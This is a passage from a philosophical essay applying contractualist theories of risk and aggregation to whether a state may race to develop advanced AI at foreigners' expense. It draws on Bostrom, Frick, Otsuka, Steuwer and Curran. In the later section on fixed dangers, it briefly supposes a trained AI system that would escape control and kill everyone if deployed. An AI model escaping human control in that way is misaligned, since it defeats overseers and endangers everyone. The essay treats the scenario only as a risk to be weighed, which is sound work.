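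On this reasoning, whether the farmer can reasonably reject the race because of the danger to her depends on the size of the added risk. Below the break-even risk of about 1 in 70,000 (5 hours divided by 40 years), her complaint is weaker than a citizen's, so she can't. Above that level her complaint is the stronger one. It is seven times as strong as the citizen's at a risk of 1 in 10,000, and about 700 times as strong at 1 in 100.

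When the farmer's objection succeeds, it rests on her complaint alone, which would be just as strong if she were the only person living outside the racing state. So a government cannot dismiss her objection on the ground that it adds together different people's complaints, which contractualists reject.

Even a tenth of the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is well above 1 in 70,000. The state can argue that restraint would achieve little, and also that its citizens stand to gain more than 5 hours each. The break-even risk rises in proportion to their gain, so it would be about 1 in 7,000 if each citizen gained 50 hours. A break-even risk of 1 in 100 would require an average gain of 146 days per citizen.

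Rethink Priorities concludes in favour of malaria nets partly because a donor can do little to reduce the risk of extinction. It mentions one basis point, or 1 in 10,000, as a common assumption about how much such efforts might reduce that risk. It concedes that if the risk from AI is high enough, and the donor can reduce it by enough, preventing extinction is the better choice even on contractualist terms. A government deciding whether to race may well have more influence over the risk than any donor. Its citizens would each lose only 5 hours from restraint, so reducing the risk by even one basis point is enough to give the farmer the stronger complaint.

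### What the farmer might gain from AI

The running case assumes that the farmer gains nothing from the race. This is hard to defend in other cases, since advanced AI might bring her better medicine or a richer country to live in. Her complaint should be based only on her net loss. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a benefit of 30 hours would reduce her complaint to the level of a citizen's, and a benefit of more than 35 hours would put the race in her own interest.

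Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the case that people now alive have far more than this to gain. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

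(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the same calculation would still allow a risk of up to a third.

These thresholds come from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. But restraint usually delays superintelligence rather than preventing it, so the farmer's risk is that she dies before it arrives. In Bostrom's model, she has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any given year. If she were certain to receive the 1,400 years as soon as the technology arrived, a year's delay would benefit her only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 2.4 percentage points. She should accept a delay of up to about five months to avoid a risk of 1 in 100, and up to about a day and a half to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000. On these assumptions, a racing government could give her the same answer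 that Frick's doctors give the parents, even at the worst of the three levels.

The surgery analogy works for the farmer only if she would share in the benefits as well as the risk. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and more to gain. The farmer is poor, so she might have better reason than most citizens of the racing state to be impatient. But Bostrom also notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others. He leaves that question outside the scope of his paper, though it is the main one for the farmer.

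One might reply that even a small chance of the treatment would outweigh the added risk. If restraint delays superintelligence by five years, during which she has about a 12% chance of dying, then a 1-in-300 chance of receiving the 1,400 years would outweigh an added risk of 1 in 100. The arithmetic is correct, but it's a strange thing to tell her. Rethink Priorities doubts that contractualists should let an ever larger value make up for an ever smaller probability, because they discount by probability to capture what people could reasonably accept from one another, not because they care about expected value for its own sake. The remark concerns remote chances of horrendous suffering, but it applies equally to remote chances of living 1,400 years. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, which suggests that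 they do not value 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40. When he allows for this, the best launch date moves later.

If the benefits of AI are more ordinary, the answer depends on the level of risk. Suppose that AI would add six months to the farmer's life through better drugs and faster growth, provided she was still alive when it arrived. A five-year delay would then shorten her life by about three weeks on average. She loses far more than that, 146 days, from a risk of 1 in 100, so she still has a strong complaint at that level. But she loses only 35 hours from a risk of 1 in 10,000, so at that level the race would be good for her. Her complaint at the middle level therefore holds only if she gets almost nothing out of AI, or if restraint would bring her the same things nearly as soon.

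Restraint may take much less than five years. Bostrom himself advises moving quickly until the systems are ready and then pausing before full deployment, because safety researchers will learn fastest once they can study the real system. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts some months or a few years. Long waits make less sense if safety research is very fast, because a short pause is then enough, or very slow, because waiting then achieves little.

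A state that cares more about being first than about reducing the risks is likely to skip the pause. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% for a full-speed race and 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months. If we use these figures in Bostrom's simple model and assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone, the farmer can expect 280 years of life with the race and about 970 with the pause. Someone can therefore accept everything Bostrom says about the benefits and still object to such a race.

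Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work towards less scrupulous developers, or lead to conflict when one country accuses another of cheating. He does not offer his models as a policy, but Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that the race will kill him before he is 65. Older people have less time to wait for a cure for ageing, but this gives them a reason to hurry only if the race is unlikely to kill them before a cure arrives.

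### The patient who cannot wait

Contractualists compare the strongest complaint on each side, so the average citizen's 5 hours may be the wrong figure to set against the farmer's loss. Some people would lose far more from restraint. Suppose the race raises a fatally ill patient's chance of receiving a cure in time by one percentage point, and the cure would give her 20 more years. With restraint, she would lose 73 days on average (1% of 20 years). A foreigner with 40 years left would have an equally strong complaint against a 0.5% risk of death.

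If there is such a patient, the break-even risk rises from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 200. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the patient's complaint is about fifty times as strong as the farmer's. At 1 in 100, the farmer's complaint is stronger, because she stands to lose 146 days of life expectancy and the patient 73. But if the race improved the patient's chances by more than two percentage points, the patient's complaint would be stronger even at 1 in 100. The patient also runs the added risk, but this makes little difference if she is very ill. With two years left to live, she loses about a week of life expectancy from a risk of 1 in 100.

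The argument needs only one such patient, because if foreigners cannot add up their complaints, they cannot outweigh hers by their numbers. She need not be a citizen. She might live in the village next to the farmer's, and the government could then say that it was racing for the sake of foreigners as well. Her reason for wanting speed is generic in the sense that contractualists require, since anyone with a fatal illness would have it.

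It is less clear whether the race would raise anyone's chances by a whole percentage point. Bostrom expects that even AI systems close to general intelligence would be slow to reduce death rates, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. A patient with six months to live will probably die whichever policy is chosen, and someone with fifteen years left may live to see the cure either way. The complaint is strongest for somebody whose disease would kill her after the race had produced a cure but before restraint had done so. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay, so many people would be in that position if the cures came. But nobody can now be confident of being one of them, and on the ex ante view each patient must discount her complaint for that uncertainty.

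The farmer can also propose a narrower form of restraint that slows the development of general systems but leaves medical AI alone. Bostrom allows that specialised systems might produce a medical breakthrough without full deployment of AGI. If so, the patient would lose much less from restraint, and a much smaller risk would be enough to make the farmer's objection the stronger one. The state would then have to show that the cure depended on racing to build the most dangerous systems.

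She might add that the race would kill her, whereas restraint would only fail to save the patient from a disease. Rethink Priorities suggests that harming some people to help another is harder to justify than leaving them without help. If so, 73 days of life the state fails to provide may count for less than 73 days it takes away, and the break-even risk would be somewhat below 1 in 200. How far below depends on how much more harming matters than failing to help, and contractualists have no agreed figure for that.

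### Glass Box Villain

Rüger thinks contractualists should not measure complaints by prospects. In his example Glass Box Villain, a villain has put 26 hostages into separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box or at the other 25, and if you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. If he fires at the ordinary box, the person inside dies. If he fires at the other 25, the glass stops the bullets, but the debris permanently disfigures the people inside, leaving each at a well-being of 9.5 out of 10.

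Suppose you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box. Any contractualist would save her, because she would lose 10 points and none of the others would lose more than half a point. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Firing at that box gives each of them an expected well-being of 9.62, and firing at the others gives each of them 9.52. Firing at the ordinary box is now in everyone's interest beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist has to let the villain kill whoever is in it. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make it right to kill someone to spare other people a minor injury.

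The verdict also changes with the number of hostages. With ten hostages, the same calculation gives 9 for firing at the ordinary box and 9.55 for firing at the rest, so the person in the ordinary box lives. With more than 21, that person dies. Yet nobody's injury is any worse because more people suffer the same one. Rüger concludes that Frick's view allows small harms to be added up, which contractualism was meant to rule out.

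Frick can accept the verdict. Adding hostages lowers each one's chance of being in the ordinary box, so the number of hostages affects what is best for each of them, considered alone. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". Rüger grants that his objection partly assumes its conclusion, since anyone who already thinks prospects are what matter will find nothing wrong with the result. Frick cannot easily escape the verdict by appealing to other moral considerations, as he does when many lives are at stake. The obvious one, total well-being, supports the same verdict, because 25 losses of half a point add up to 12.5 points, more than the 10 lost by the person who dies.

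Even if Frick is right about the hostages, that does not help a state defend the race. Each hostage might be the one who dies or one of those who escape injury. The farmer in the running case has no such chance of ending up on the winning side, because she already knows that she is a foreigner.

The example raises the worry that a government could weaken the objections to its policy by not looking into who was in danger. Suppose the race might cause a war that would kill 100 million people, all in one region. If the government knew which region, the people living there would have complaints about 80 times as strong as if the danger were spread evenly over 8 billion foreigners. As long as the government doesn't know, everyone's complaint stays small.

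Frick answers this with a variation on the vaccine case, in which a very expensive test could identify the children whom the vaccine will not protect. He thinks the doctors may go ahead without the test, given "justifiable limits on the resources we can be expected to expend" on finding out more. A state that spends heavily on winning the race could hardly claim it could not afford to study who would die if the race went wrong.

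Steuwer would go further. On his version of ex ante contractualism, a person whose fate is already fixed when the decision is made has a full-strength complaint, even if nobody knows who that person is. This applies to the hostage in the ordinary box, so Steuwer can justify saving that hostage whether or not the glass is clear. His view seems to give the farmer less support. The catastrophe in the running case would kill every foreigner, so the government is uncertain whether there will be any victims, not who they would be.

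## Objections based on who would be harmed in the outcome (ex post contractualism)

Ex post contractualists measure complaints by the harms people suffer in the foreseeable outcomes of a policy, whoever those people turn out to be. If the catastrophe happens, the farmer will lose 40 years of life, but an ex ante contractualist would count her complaint as 21 minutes at the lowest level of risk. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, describes the ex post approach as letting each person "peek ahead" at how things will turn out for her before she accepts or rejects a principle.

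The case for looking ahead to the outcome is easiest to see in the Unexploded Mine, an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that Suikkanen discusses. A hundred labourers are about to till a field, and one of them is certain to hit a mine. Only you can remove it, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. The explosion would harm its victim ten times as much as the pneumonia would harm you. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being the victim, so on the ex ante view each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau thinks you should go out, because you know that someone will suffer the greater harm and it makes no moral difference that you don't know who.

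### Scanlon's original view and air travel

Scanlon had argued this way since 1982. Suppose a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose a certain principle. Some people, whom he calls the Losers, might still do extremely badly under it, while under another principle nobody would do nearly as badly. Scanlon thought the Losers would have a reasonable complaint, however good their chances had been at the start. In his 1998 book he proposed starting with the greatest burden a principle could impose on anyone and asking whether that burden was a reason to reject it. On this approach, the complaint against a harm is no weaker because the harm is improbable.

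Ex post contractualism seems to forbid air travel. Falling debris killed Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, and no passenger would have lost anything comparable if the planes had stayed on the ground. Steuwer's other examples are higher speed limits and large construction projects, which also eventually kill people. Fried uses John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for the result, in which somebody can veto almost anything anyone does.

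In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon tries to avoid gridlock with a principle that permits risky projects if the people running them take enough care. Someone injured despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject the principle. But the people who benefit can reply that they have done enough to protect others, and that a stricter rule would constrain their lives too much. Engineers may therefore build new transmission towers to improve television reception, even if some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's.

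Fried suspects that Scanlon treats Jones differently from the workers only because Jones's suffering is certain. She objects that whether a harm is certain often depends on how one describes the case. If 10 million people have a vaccine that kills one person in a million, one can say that it is very unlikely to kill any given patient or that about ten people will die.

A racing state gains little by appealing to its precautions, because by definition it puts being first ahead of reducing the risks. A state that raced while spending heavily on safety could make the appeal more convincingly, but it would have to say how much care was enough. Fried doubts that contractualists can settle that without weighing a few people's injuries against small benefits to many others, which is the kind of reasoning they set out to avoid.

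### Dust, Wheel, Guns and Gas

Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, discounts a complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, whereas Frick discounts it by each particular person's chance of suffering it. In the Unexploded Mine case, someone is certain to be injured, so Otsuka applies no discount. If there were only a 50% chance that the field contained a mine, the complaint would be half as strong.

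Otsuka defends this with a series of cases, which Steuwer retells and extends. In each case, a comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people unless the government stops it in one of two ways. If it chooses the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. If it chooses the second, 40 million Californians will each face a 1 in 40 million risk of death. The cases differ only in how that risk arises.

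In Dust, the government releases a cloud that will kill exactly one Californian, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody can detect in time. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball on one Californian at random, and nothing beforehand determines which. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has its own 1 in 40 million chance of firing. The chance that at least one person dies is then

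1 − (1 − 1/40,000,000)^40,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Steuwer adds a fourth case, Gas, in which the government releases a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic. If it does, it kills every Californian; otherwise it harms nobody.

| Case | Each Californian's risk | Chance that someone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 |
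| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

On ex ante contractualism of Frick's kind, each Californian has the same trivial complaint in all four cases, so Bob should keep his leg. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose the leg in Dust and in Wheel, because a Californian is otherwise certain to die. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a complaint against death, discounted by 37%, which presumably still outweighs Bob's complaint against losing a leg. There is also a 26% chance that at least two people will die and an 8% chance that at least three will, so the second and third worst-off have weaker complaints.

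Reibetanz Moreau would stop before Guns and count a victim's full complaint only when it is certain that there will be a victim. Steuwer objects that certainty should not matter so much, because a remote possibility can remove it. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. Someone seems certain to be harmed, but the coin might land on its edge. That remote possibility should hardly change what we may do, so it is better to discount the complaint gradually as the probability of a victim falls.

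In Gas, however, gradual discounting leaves almost nothing of the Californians' complaint. Everyone shares the same fate, so the chance that someone dies is the same as the chance that any given person dies, 1 in 40 million. Bob's complaint against losing his leg is stronger than the worst-off Californian's complaint against that risk, so on this view the government must release the gas.

Many people will find it odd to protect the Californians from the wheel but not from the gas when the expected number of deaths is the same. Victor Tadros argues that we have a special reason to avoid options in which someone is certain to die. He would prefer a 75% chance that at least one person dies, including a 25% chance that two do, to one certain death. Steuwer replies that dying is just as bad for a person when others die too, so the second victim should count as much as the first. But he sees no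 way for an ex post contractualist to act on this in Gas without adding together 40 million tiny complaints. If that is permissible, it is hard to see why we may not also add together the football fans' complaints and leave Jones in pain.

Otsuka's position is less clear. When neither the number of victims nor their identities are known, he favours preventing the greatest expected harm. This seems to mean sparing the Californians in Gas, and it would mean counting 8,000 expected deaths in the running case. But that total adds up harms to different people, so the farmer cannot appeal to it as long as complaints may be compared only one by one.

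A worldwide AI catastrophe is like Gas. The foreigners face a *correlated risk*, one that strikes everyone or no one. There is only a 1 in a million chance that anyone dies, so an ex post contractualist discounts a foreigner's loss of 40 years to 21 minutes. That is less than one citizen's loss of 5 hours, so the state may race. If the race instead exposed each of the 8 billion foreigners to an *independent risk* of 1 in a million, one that strikes each person separately, about 8,000 of them would almost certainly die. An ex post contractualist would then compare one foreigner's full loss of 40 years with the citizen's 5 hours, and forbid the race.

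The farmer has exactly the same complaint on the ex post view as on the ex ante view. This is also true at the two higher levels, where her complaint outweighs a citizen's on either view. If complaints are compared one by one, the dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualists therefore makes no difference to how they assess the danger that people fear most from the race.

### Arthur's donation

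Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues for the same conclusion with a case about AI. She is arguing against longtermism, the view that we have compelling moral reasons to improve the prospects of people in the very far future, but her argument does not depend on when the people at risk live.

In her example, Catastrophic Risk, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay either to treat ten patients or to fund research on AI security. The patients will almost certainly live if he pays for their treatment and will certainly die if he doesn't. A country of 100 million people faces a 1 in a million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and funding the research would halve that risk to 5 in 10 million. Multiplying the reduction by the population gives 50 lives saved in expectation, 40 more than the treatment would save.

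An ex ante contractualist would tell Arthur to treat the patients, since each of them gains far more than any member of the public. An ex post contractualist might seem to have to prefer the research, because 50 deaths are worse than ten. Curran agrees that this would be tempting if the 100 million people faced independent risks. About 100 would then die without the donation to research and about 50 with it, so Arthur could reasonably expect to save about 50 people.

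But the risk is correlated, so the catastrophe kills either all 100 million people or none, and there is no outcome in which 50 or 100 die. The donation changes the probability of catastrophe by only 5 in 10 million, so each of the 100 million complaints against death has to be discounted by 99.99995%. Each is therefore tiny compared with a patient's complaint, which is hardly discounted at all. So the ex post contractualist must also treat the ten patients.

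For Curran, an expected number of lives matters morally only as a guide to what is likely to happen, which affects how we can justify ourselves. If the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the ten patients that about 50 other people would have died had he treated them. He cannot say this about the catastrophe, because he is almost certain that treating them would not lead to anyone else's death. If he funds the research instead, the patients will die for the sake of people who would almost certainly have been fine anyway. Curran thinks this should persuade even contractualists who allow some adding up of complaints, since the complaints of those at risk from the catastrophe are discounted so heavily that they are not relevant to the patients' complaints.

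She considers a way around this that she credits to Kacper Kowalczyk. Arthur could first decide which harms are serious enough to be weighed against the patients' deaths, and only then discount them for probability. Being killed by AI is as bad as being killed by a disease, so all 100 million complaints would pass the first step. Discounted and added together, they would count as much as 50 deaths, and the research would take priority.

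Curran replies with the example of a planned flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers a lot of time, but it would expose the islander to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. Most people would allow it. But if we judge relevance before discounting, the passengers' convenience is too trivial to be weighed against a death, so the flight path is forbidden however small the risk. Curran concludes that the proposal would make ex post contractualists "unworkably risk averse".

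Her reply applies even more directly to the race than to Arthur's donation, because the racing state's citizens are in much the same position as the passengers. Five hours is trivial beside 40 years, so if one judged relevance before discounting for probability, the farmer's objection would rule out the race whether her risk was 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion. The same reasoning would rule out every flight over Malawi.

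In other respects the farmer is in a better position than the people Arthur might protect. The claims competing with theirs are about as strong as claims can be. Each patient's complaint is roughly 2 million times as strong as that of a member of the public, so no plausible adjustment would reverse the result. In the farmer's case, a citizen's 5 hours is only about fourteen times her 21 minutes, so a modest increase in the estimated risk, or in how much her loss should count, would reverse the result.

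Her loss should probably count for more, because Arthur would only be failing to prevent a catastrophe, while the racing state would be helping to cause one. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that both law and ordinary moral reasoning put avoiding harm before providing benefits. American health and safety rules, for example, commonly demand more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify. Anyone who thinks an hour the state takes from a foreigner matters more than fourteen hours it fails to give a citizen must reject the race even at a risk of 1 in a million.

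Curran's argument also does not undermine complaints about the higher levels of risk. She emphasises that long-term projects generate weak complaints because we can change the distant future only slightly, whether the original danger is large or small. A government deciding whether to race, however, may change the danger a good deal. At an added risk of 1 in 100, it still expects, in the everyday sense, that nobody will die, yet the discounted complaint is worth 146 days. Curran also allows that a small improvement may matter more to people already in great danger, because they are worse off to begin with. If the farmer faces a substantial risk from AI even under restraint, that is a reason to give any added risk some extra weight.

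### Smaller disasters and ordinary accidents

Many possible disasters would kill some people and spare others, and ex ante and ex post contractualists assess these risks differently. Suppose the race adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that would kill a tenth of humanity, and nobody can tell which tenth. The farmer's own added risk is 1 in a million, so ex ante her complaint is worth 21 minutes. But the chance that someone dies is 1 in 100,000, so ex post the strongest complaint is worth ten times as much, or 3.5 hours. This is still a little less than a citizen's 5 hours.

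More generally, if an event has probability *q* and would kill a fraction *f* of the foreigners at random, the strongest complaint is 40 years × *q* × *f* on the ex ante view and 40 years × *q* on the ex post view. The following disasters all have the same expected toll of 8,000 foreign deaths:

| Chance of the event | Foreigners it would kill | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
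|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8 billion | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 800 million | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 million | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 800,000 | 21 minutes | 146 days |
| Certain | 8,000 | 21 minutes | 40 years |

An ex ante contractualist allows the race in every row. An ex post contractualist allows it in the first two rows and forbids it in the rest, and the verdict changes when the event would kill about 560 million people. So for the same expected number of deaths, the ex post view is most permissive about a disaster that kills everyone. Kent wanted to limit the risk of such a disaster to about 10^-15 a year, but the ex post view accepts it up to about 1 in 70,000. The ex post view instead puts its severe limit on independent risks, which must stay below about 2 in 10^15 for each foreigner because otherwise the chance that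 at least one of the 8 billion dies is too high. Few people who worry about AI would want a stricter limit on independent risks than on the risk of killing everyone.

A race would probably cause many independent harms as well. A government in a hurry might allow companies to export medical software that occasionally recommends a fatal dose, or control systems that fail in traffic. If these kill even one foreigner who would have survived under a policy of restraint, an ex post contractualist can weigh a complaint worth decades of life against each citizen's 5 hours. The farmer's best ex post argument against the race may then be that it would cause a few deaths from badly tested products, which are far more likely than extinction from superintelligence.

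But this is the air travel problem again, and the ex post view also produces complaints against restraint. Suikkanen reports that Sune Holm and Aaron James defend aviation partly because it also saves lives, so a ban would have victims too. The same may be true of AI. Suppose the race would bring a medical breakthrough forward by a year. On the ex ante view, the patient who cannot wait had only a modest complaint, because no patient can be confident of being the one saved. On the ex post view, the complaint is stronger, because someone is almost certain to be saved. If that person would gain 20 years, the farmer's complaint about the catastrophe is weaker than the patient's unless the added risk is more than about 1 in 3, even allowing for the chance that the catastrophe also kills the patient. If there is only an even chance that racing would bring any cure forward, the threshold is still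 about 1 in 5.

These alarming figures arise because the ex post contractualist discounts deaths that would all occur together but not scattered deaths, some of which will occur under either policy. A person killed by faulty software might lose 40 years of life, which outweighs the patient's 20, and a sick child whom the cure would have saved might lose 70. The decision could depend on which policy's unluckiest victim would lose the most years, regardless of the risk of human extinction.

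Steuwer points out another odd result. The verdict on independent risks depends on how many people one decision covers. In his example, polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that has an independent 1 in 40 million chance of killing each person. If the state government decides for all 40 million residents, there is a 63% chance that someone will die, and the ex post contractualist forbids the chemical. If Santa Barbara County decides for its own 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1%, which may be low enough to permit it. If so, every county could permissibly add the chemical for its own residents, but the state could not add it for all of them at once, although each resident faces the same risk either way.

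An AI developer could exploit this. Suppose a new system has a 1 in a trillion chance of killing each person exposed to it, independently of the others, and each citizen would lose 5 hours without it. Releasing it to all 8 billion foreigners creates about a 1 in 125 chance that somebody dies, which is too high. Releasing it in a country of 10 million people creates a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is acceptable. The developer could therefore release it everywhere by dividing the world into 800 regions of that size and deciding about each one separately. This would not work for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the chance that someone dies is then the same for any number of people.

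### Complaints about having been put at risk

Suikkanen seeks a middle position he calls risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism. Like Scanlon's original view, it does not discount harms by their probability, but it also counts having had to live under a risk as a burden in its own right. In an example he takes from James Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun does not fire. Smith can still complain of what Jones did. If the gun does fire, he can also complain of being shot.

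A contractualist may add together one person's complaints, because that does not involve adding across people. This lets Suikkanen agree with Frick about Mass Vaccination. If the safe vaccine paralyses a child's leg, she can object both to the paralysis and to having faced certain paralysis. If the risky vaccine fails to protect a child, she can object to dying, but she faced only a 1 in 1,000 risk. Suikkanen thinks the first child's combined complaint can be stronger if being put at serious risk counts for enough.

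It is hard to say how much weight this should get. Suikkanen shows that, by adjusting the weight, his view can be made to match any plausible set of verdicts about when to save the many and when to save the few. He presents this as an advantage, because some version of the view will give the right verdicts, whatever they are. But it also means that a government can't use his view to decide whether to race until someone has settled the weight on other grounds.

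Still, Suikkanen's view makes sense of something the farmer may well feel. If the race ends happily, she will have lost nothing, and a government might claim vindication. On this view she can reply that it gambled with her life, just as Smith can reply to Jones. Every foreigner has this complaint, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The view might also settle the contest between the patient and the victim of faulty software. If someone will die too soon under either policy, the size of the risk that each policy imposes on everyone becomes important again. Suikkanen measures a risk by both its probability and the harm it threatens, so the complaint is serious when the risk is 1 in 100 but slight when it is 1 in a million.

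### When the danger is already fixed

Steuwer rejects the ex post view, partly because he thinks a justification must be addressed to somebody. Suppose the government spares the Californians from the wheel, and Bob Johnson asks for whose sake he lost his leg. His question has no answer, because the wheel never spun and so there is no particular Californian whom it would have killed. In Dust the question has an answer, even if nobody knows it, because it was always settled which Californian the cloud would kill.

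He therefore gives complaints only to people whose identity is fixed when the government acts, and he discounts those complaints by *objective* risk, meaning chance that exists in the world rather than in our ignorance of it. The Californian with the predisposition faces certain death and has a full complaint. In Wheel, each Californian faces an objective risk of 1 in 40 million, so Bob keeps his leg. This also solves the air travel problem, because nothing about Jeb determines before the flight that the debris will hit him, so his complaint at that point is tiny.

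Steuwer calls people like Jeb luckless and people like the predisposed Californian doomed. He illustrates the difference with a Second World War story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. At an air base in the South Pacific, only one pilot in four could expect to survive his allotted missions. Under another plan, half the pilots would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would not have had to fly. The plan would have reduced deaths from three-quarters of the pilots to half, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the base was right, because the plan would have sent some men to certain death, while the existing system gave every pilot a chance of surviving.

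One might object that nothing is objectively risky if the laws of physics determine everything in advance. Steuwer replies that a risk is objective if the facts at the level of people and their choices don't settle the outcome. At that level, a coin about to be tossed has an objective 50% chance of landing heads. After the toss, while a hand covers the coin, we still say 50%, but only because we don't know how it landed.

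Advanced AI may be more like the covered coin. Once engineers have trained a system, it may already be settled whether it would escape control and kill everyone if they deployed it. In that case, a government's estimate of 1 in a million measures only the government's uncertainty, and the objective risk to the farmer is close to either 100% or zero.

The farmer's case differs from that of the Californian in Dust, who has the full complaint of a doomed victim. In Dust, the government knows that one person is doomed but not who. Here, either all 8 billion foreigners are doomed or none of them is, and the government does not know which. Steuwer wants contractualism to guide decisions by the available evidence, because a rule that depends on undiscoverable facts can't help anyone who has to choose. On that evidence, there is a 1 in a million chance that the farmer has a complaint worth 40 years,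 and otherwise she has none. The natural way to combine these possibilities is to discount as before, which again makes her complaint worth 21 minutes. Steuwer does not discuss a case of this kind, but it is hard to see how he could give her the full complaint without forbidding every action that might, for all anyone knows, be fatal.

If the government knew that a system would devastate one foreign country but did not know which one, the case would be a large version of Dust. The people of that country would be doomed, and each would have a complaint worth 40 years.

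A fixed danger also weakens the argument that the race is a good bet for the farmer because she might share in the benefits. Steuwer gives no weight to consent that people would give only because they lacked information. If the system is in fact lethal, the farmer would accept the bet only because she didn't know that, whereas if it is safe, knowing so would make her more willing to accept. Until somebody finds out whether it is lethal, neither side can say with confidence what a fully informed farmer would agree to.

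Inspection can reveal how a covered coin has landed, but not where a roulette ball will fall. Similarly, if a system's danger is already fixed, tests may be able to detect it before anyone uses the system. The farmer can then compare racing with a policy of testing first, which might remove most of the risk but would cause a short delay. A government that skipped the tests and relied on its low estimate would have a weak case for telling her that nothing better was available.

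The evidence may also change after the race has begun. Fried discusses two cases by Frances Kamm about a town's ambulances. The town may let them speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, because the risk is in each resident's interest. But it may not fit them with a device that stops the driver from braking for a pedestrian in plain view, even if braking would mean that the five patients die. Kamm's reason is that by then everyone knows the risk is no longer in the pedestrian's interest.

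Steuwer also accepts Frick's requirement that a government be able to justify each step of a policy when it takes that step. Training a powerful system might therefore be permissible at an estimated risk of 1 in a million, while releasing it would not be if tests in between had raised the estimate to 1 in 100. The farmer would then have a complaint worth 146 days, whatever her complaint was at the start of the race. A state that had made itself unable to stop, for instance by promising its military a system by a fixed date, would be like the town that disconnected the brakes.

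## Whether billions of small objections can be added together

At an added risk of 1 in a million, the farmer's complaint about losing 21 minutes is weaker than a citizen's complaint about forgoing 5 hours, whether contractualists measure complaints before the outcome or after it. But there are so many foreigners that their total loss of 2.8 billion hours exceeds the citizens' total gain of 1.7 billion. If contractualists may add complaints together, the foreigners have the stronger case.

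People who accept *no aggregation* compare complaints one at a time and side with whoever has the strongest. People who accept *full aggregation* add up all the complaints on each side and favor the side with the larger total. People who accept *limited aggregation*, a compromise between the two, add up complaints only when each is strong enough, relative to the competing complaint, to be *relevant* to it.

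Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, distinguishes three positions by asking whether you should ever let one person die in order to save enough others from paralysis, or from a mild headache. Full aggregation implies that you should in both cases, and no aggregation implies that you should in neither. Limited aggregation implies that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but that headaches never can.

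Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey that put such questions to 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave answers that fit limited aggregation, 31% refused to add in either case, and 4% added in both. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample was far from representative, but the public has sometimes reacted in the same way. In 1990 officials in Oregon caused an outcry when they proposed a cost-effectiveness ranking of treatments for the state's poorer patients that put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis.

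The strict ban on adding objections is hard to accept when the smaller harm is serious. Tomlin finds it implausible that we should let a billion people become paralysed to save one life. Scanlon himself suggested in 1998 that numbers should count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be relevant to the greater one. It is not obvious how a contractualist can say this, since each person is supposed to reject a principle only on her own behalf. But if a contractualist can, the farmer's objection, which fails alone at a risk of 1 in a million, might still succeed when added to others.

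### Which complaints are relevant

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) presents the best-known version of limited aggregation, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more that person stands to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Claims compete when they cannot both be satisfied. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. On this view, one should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

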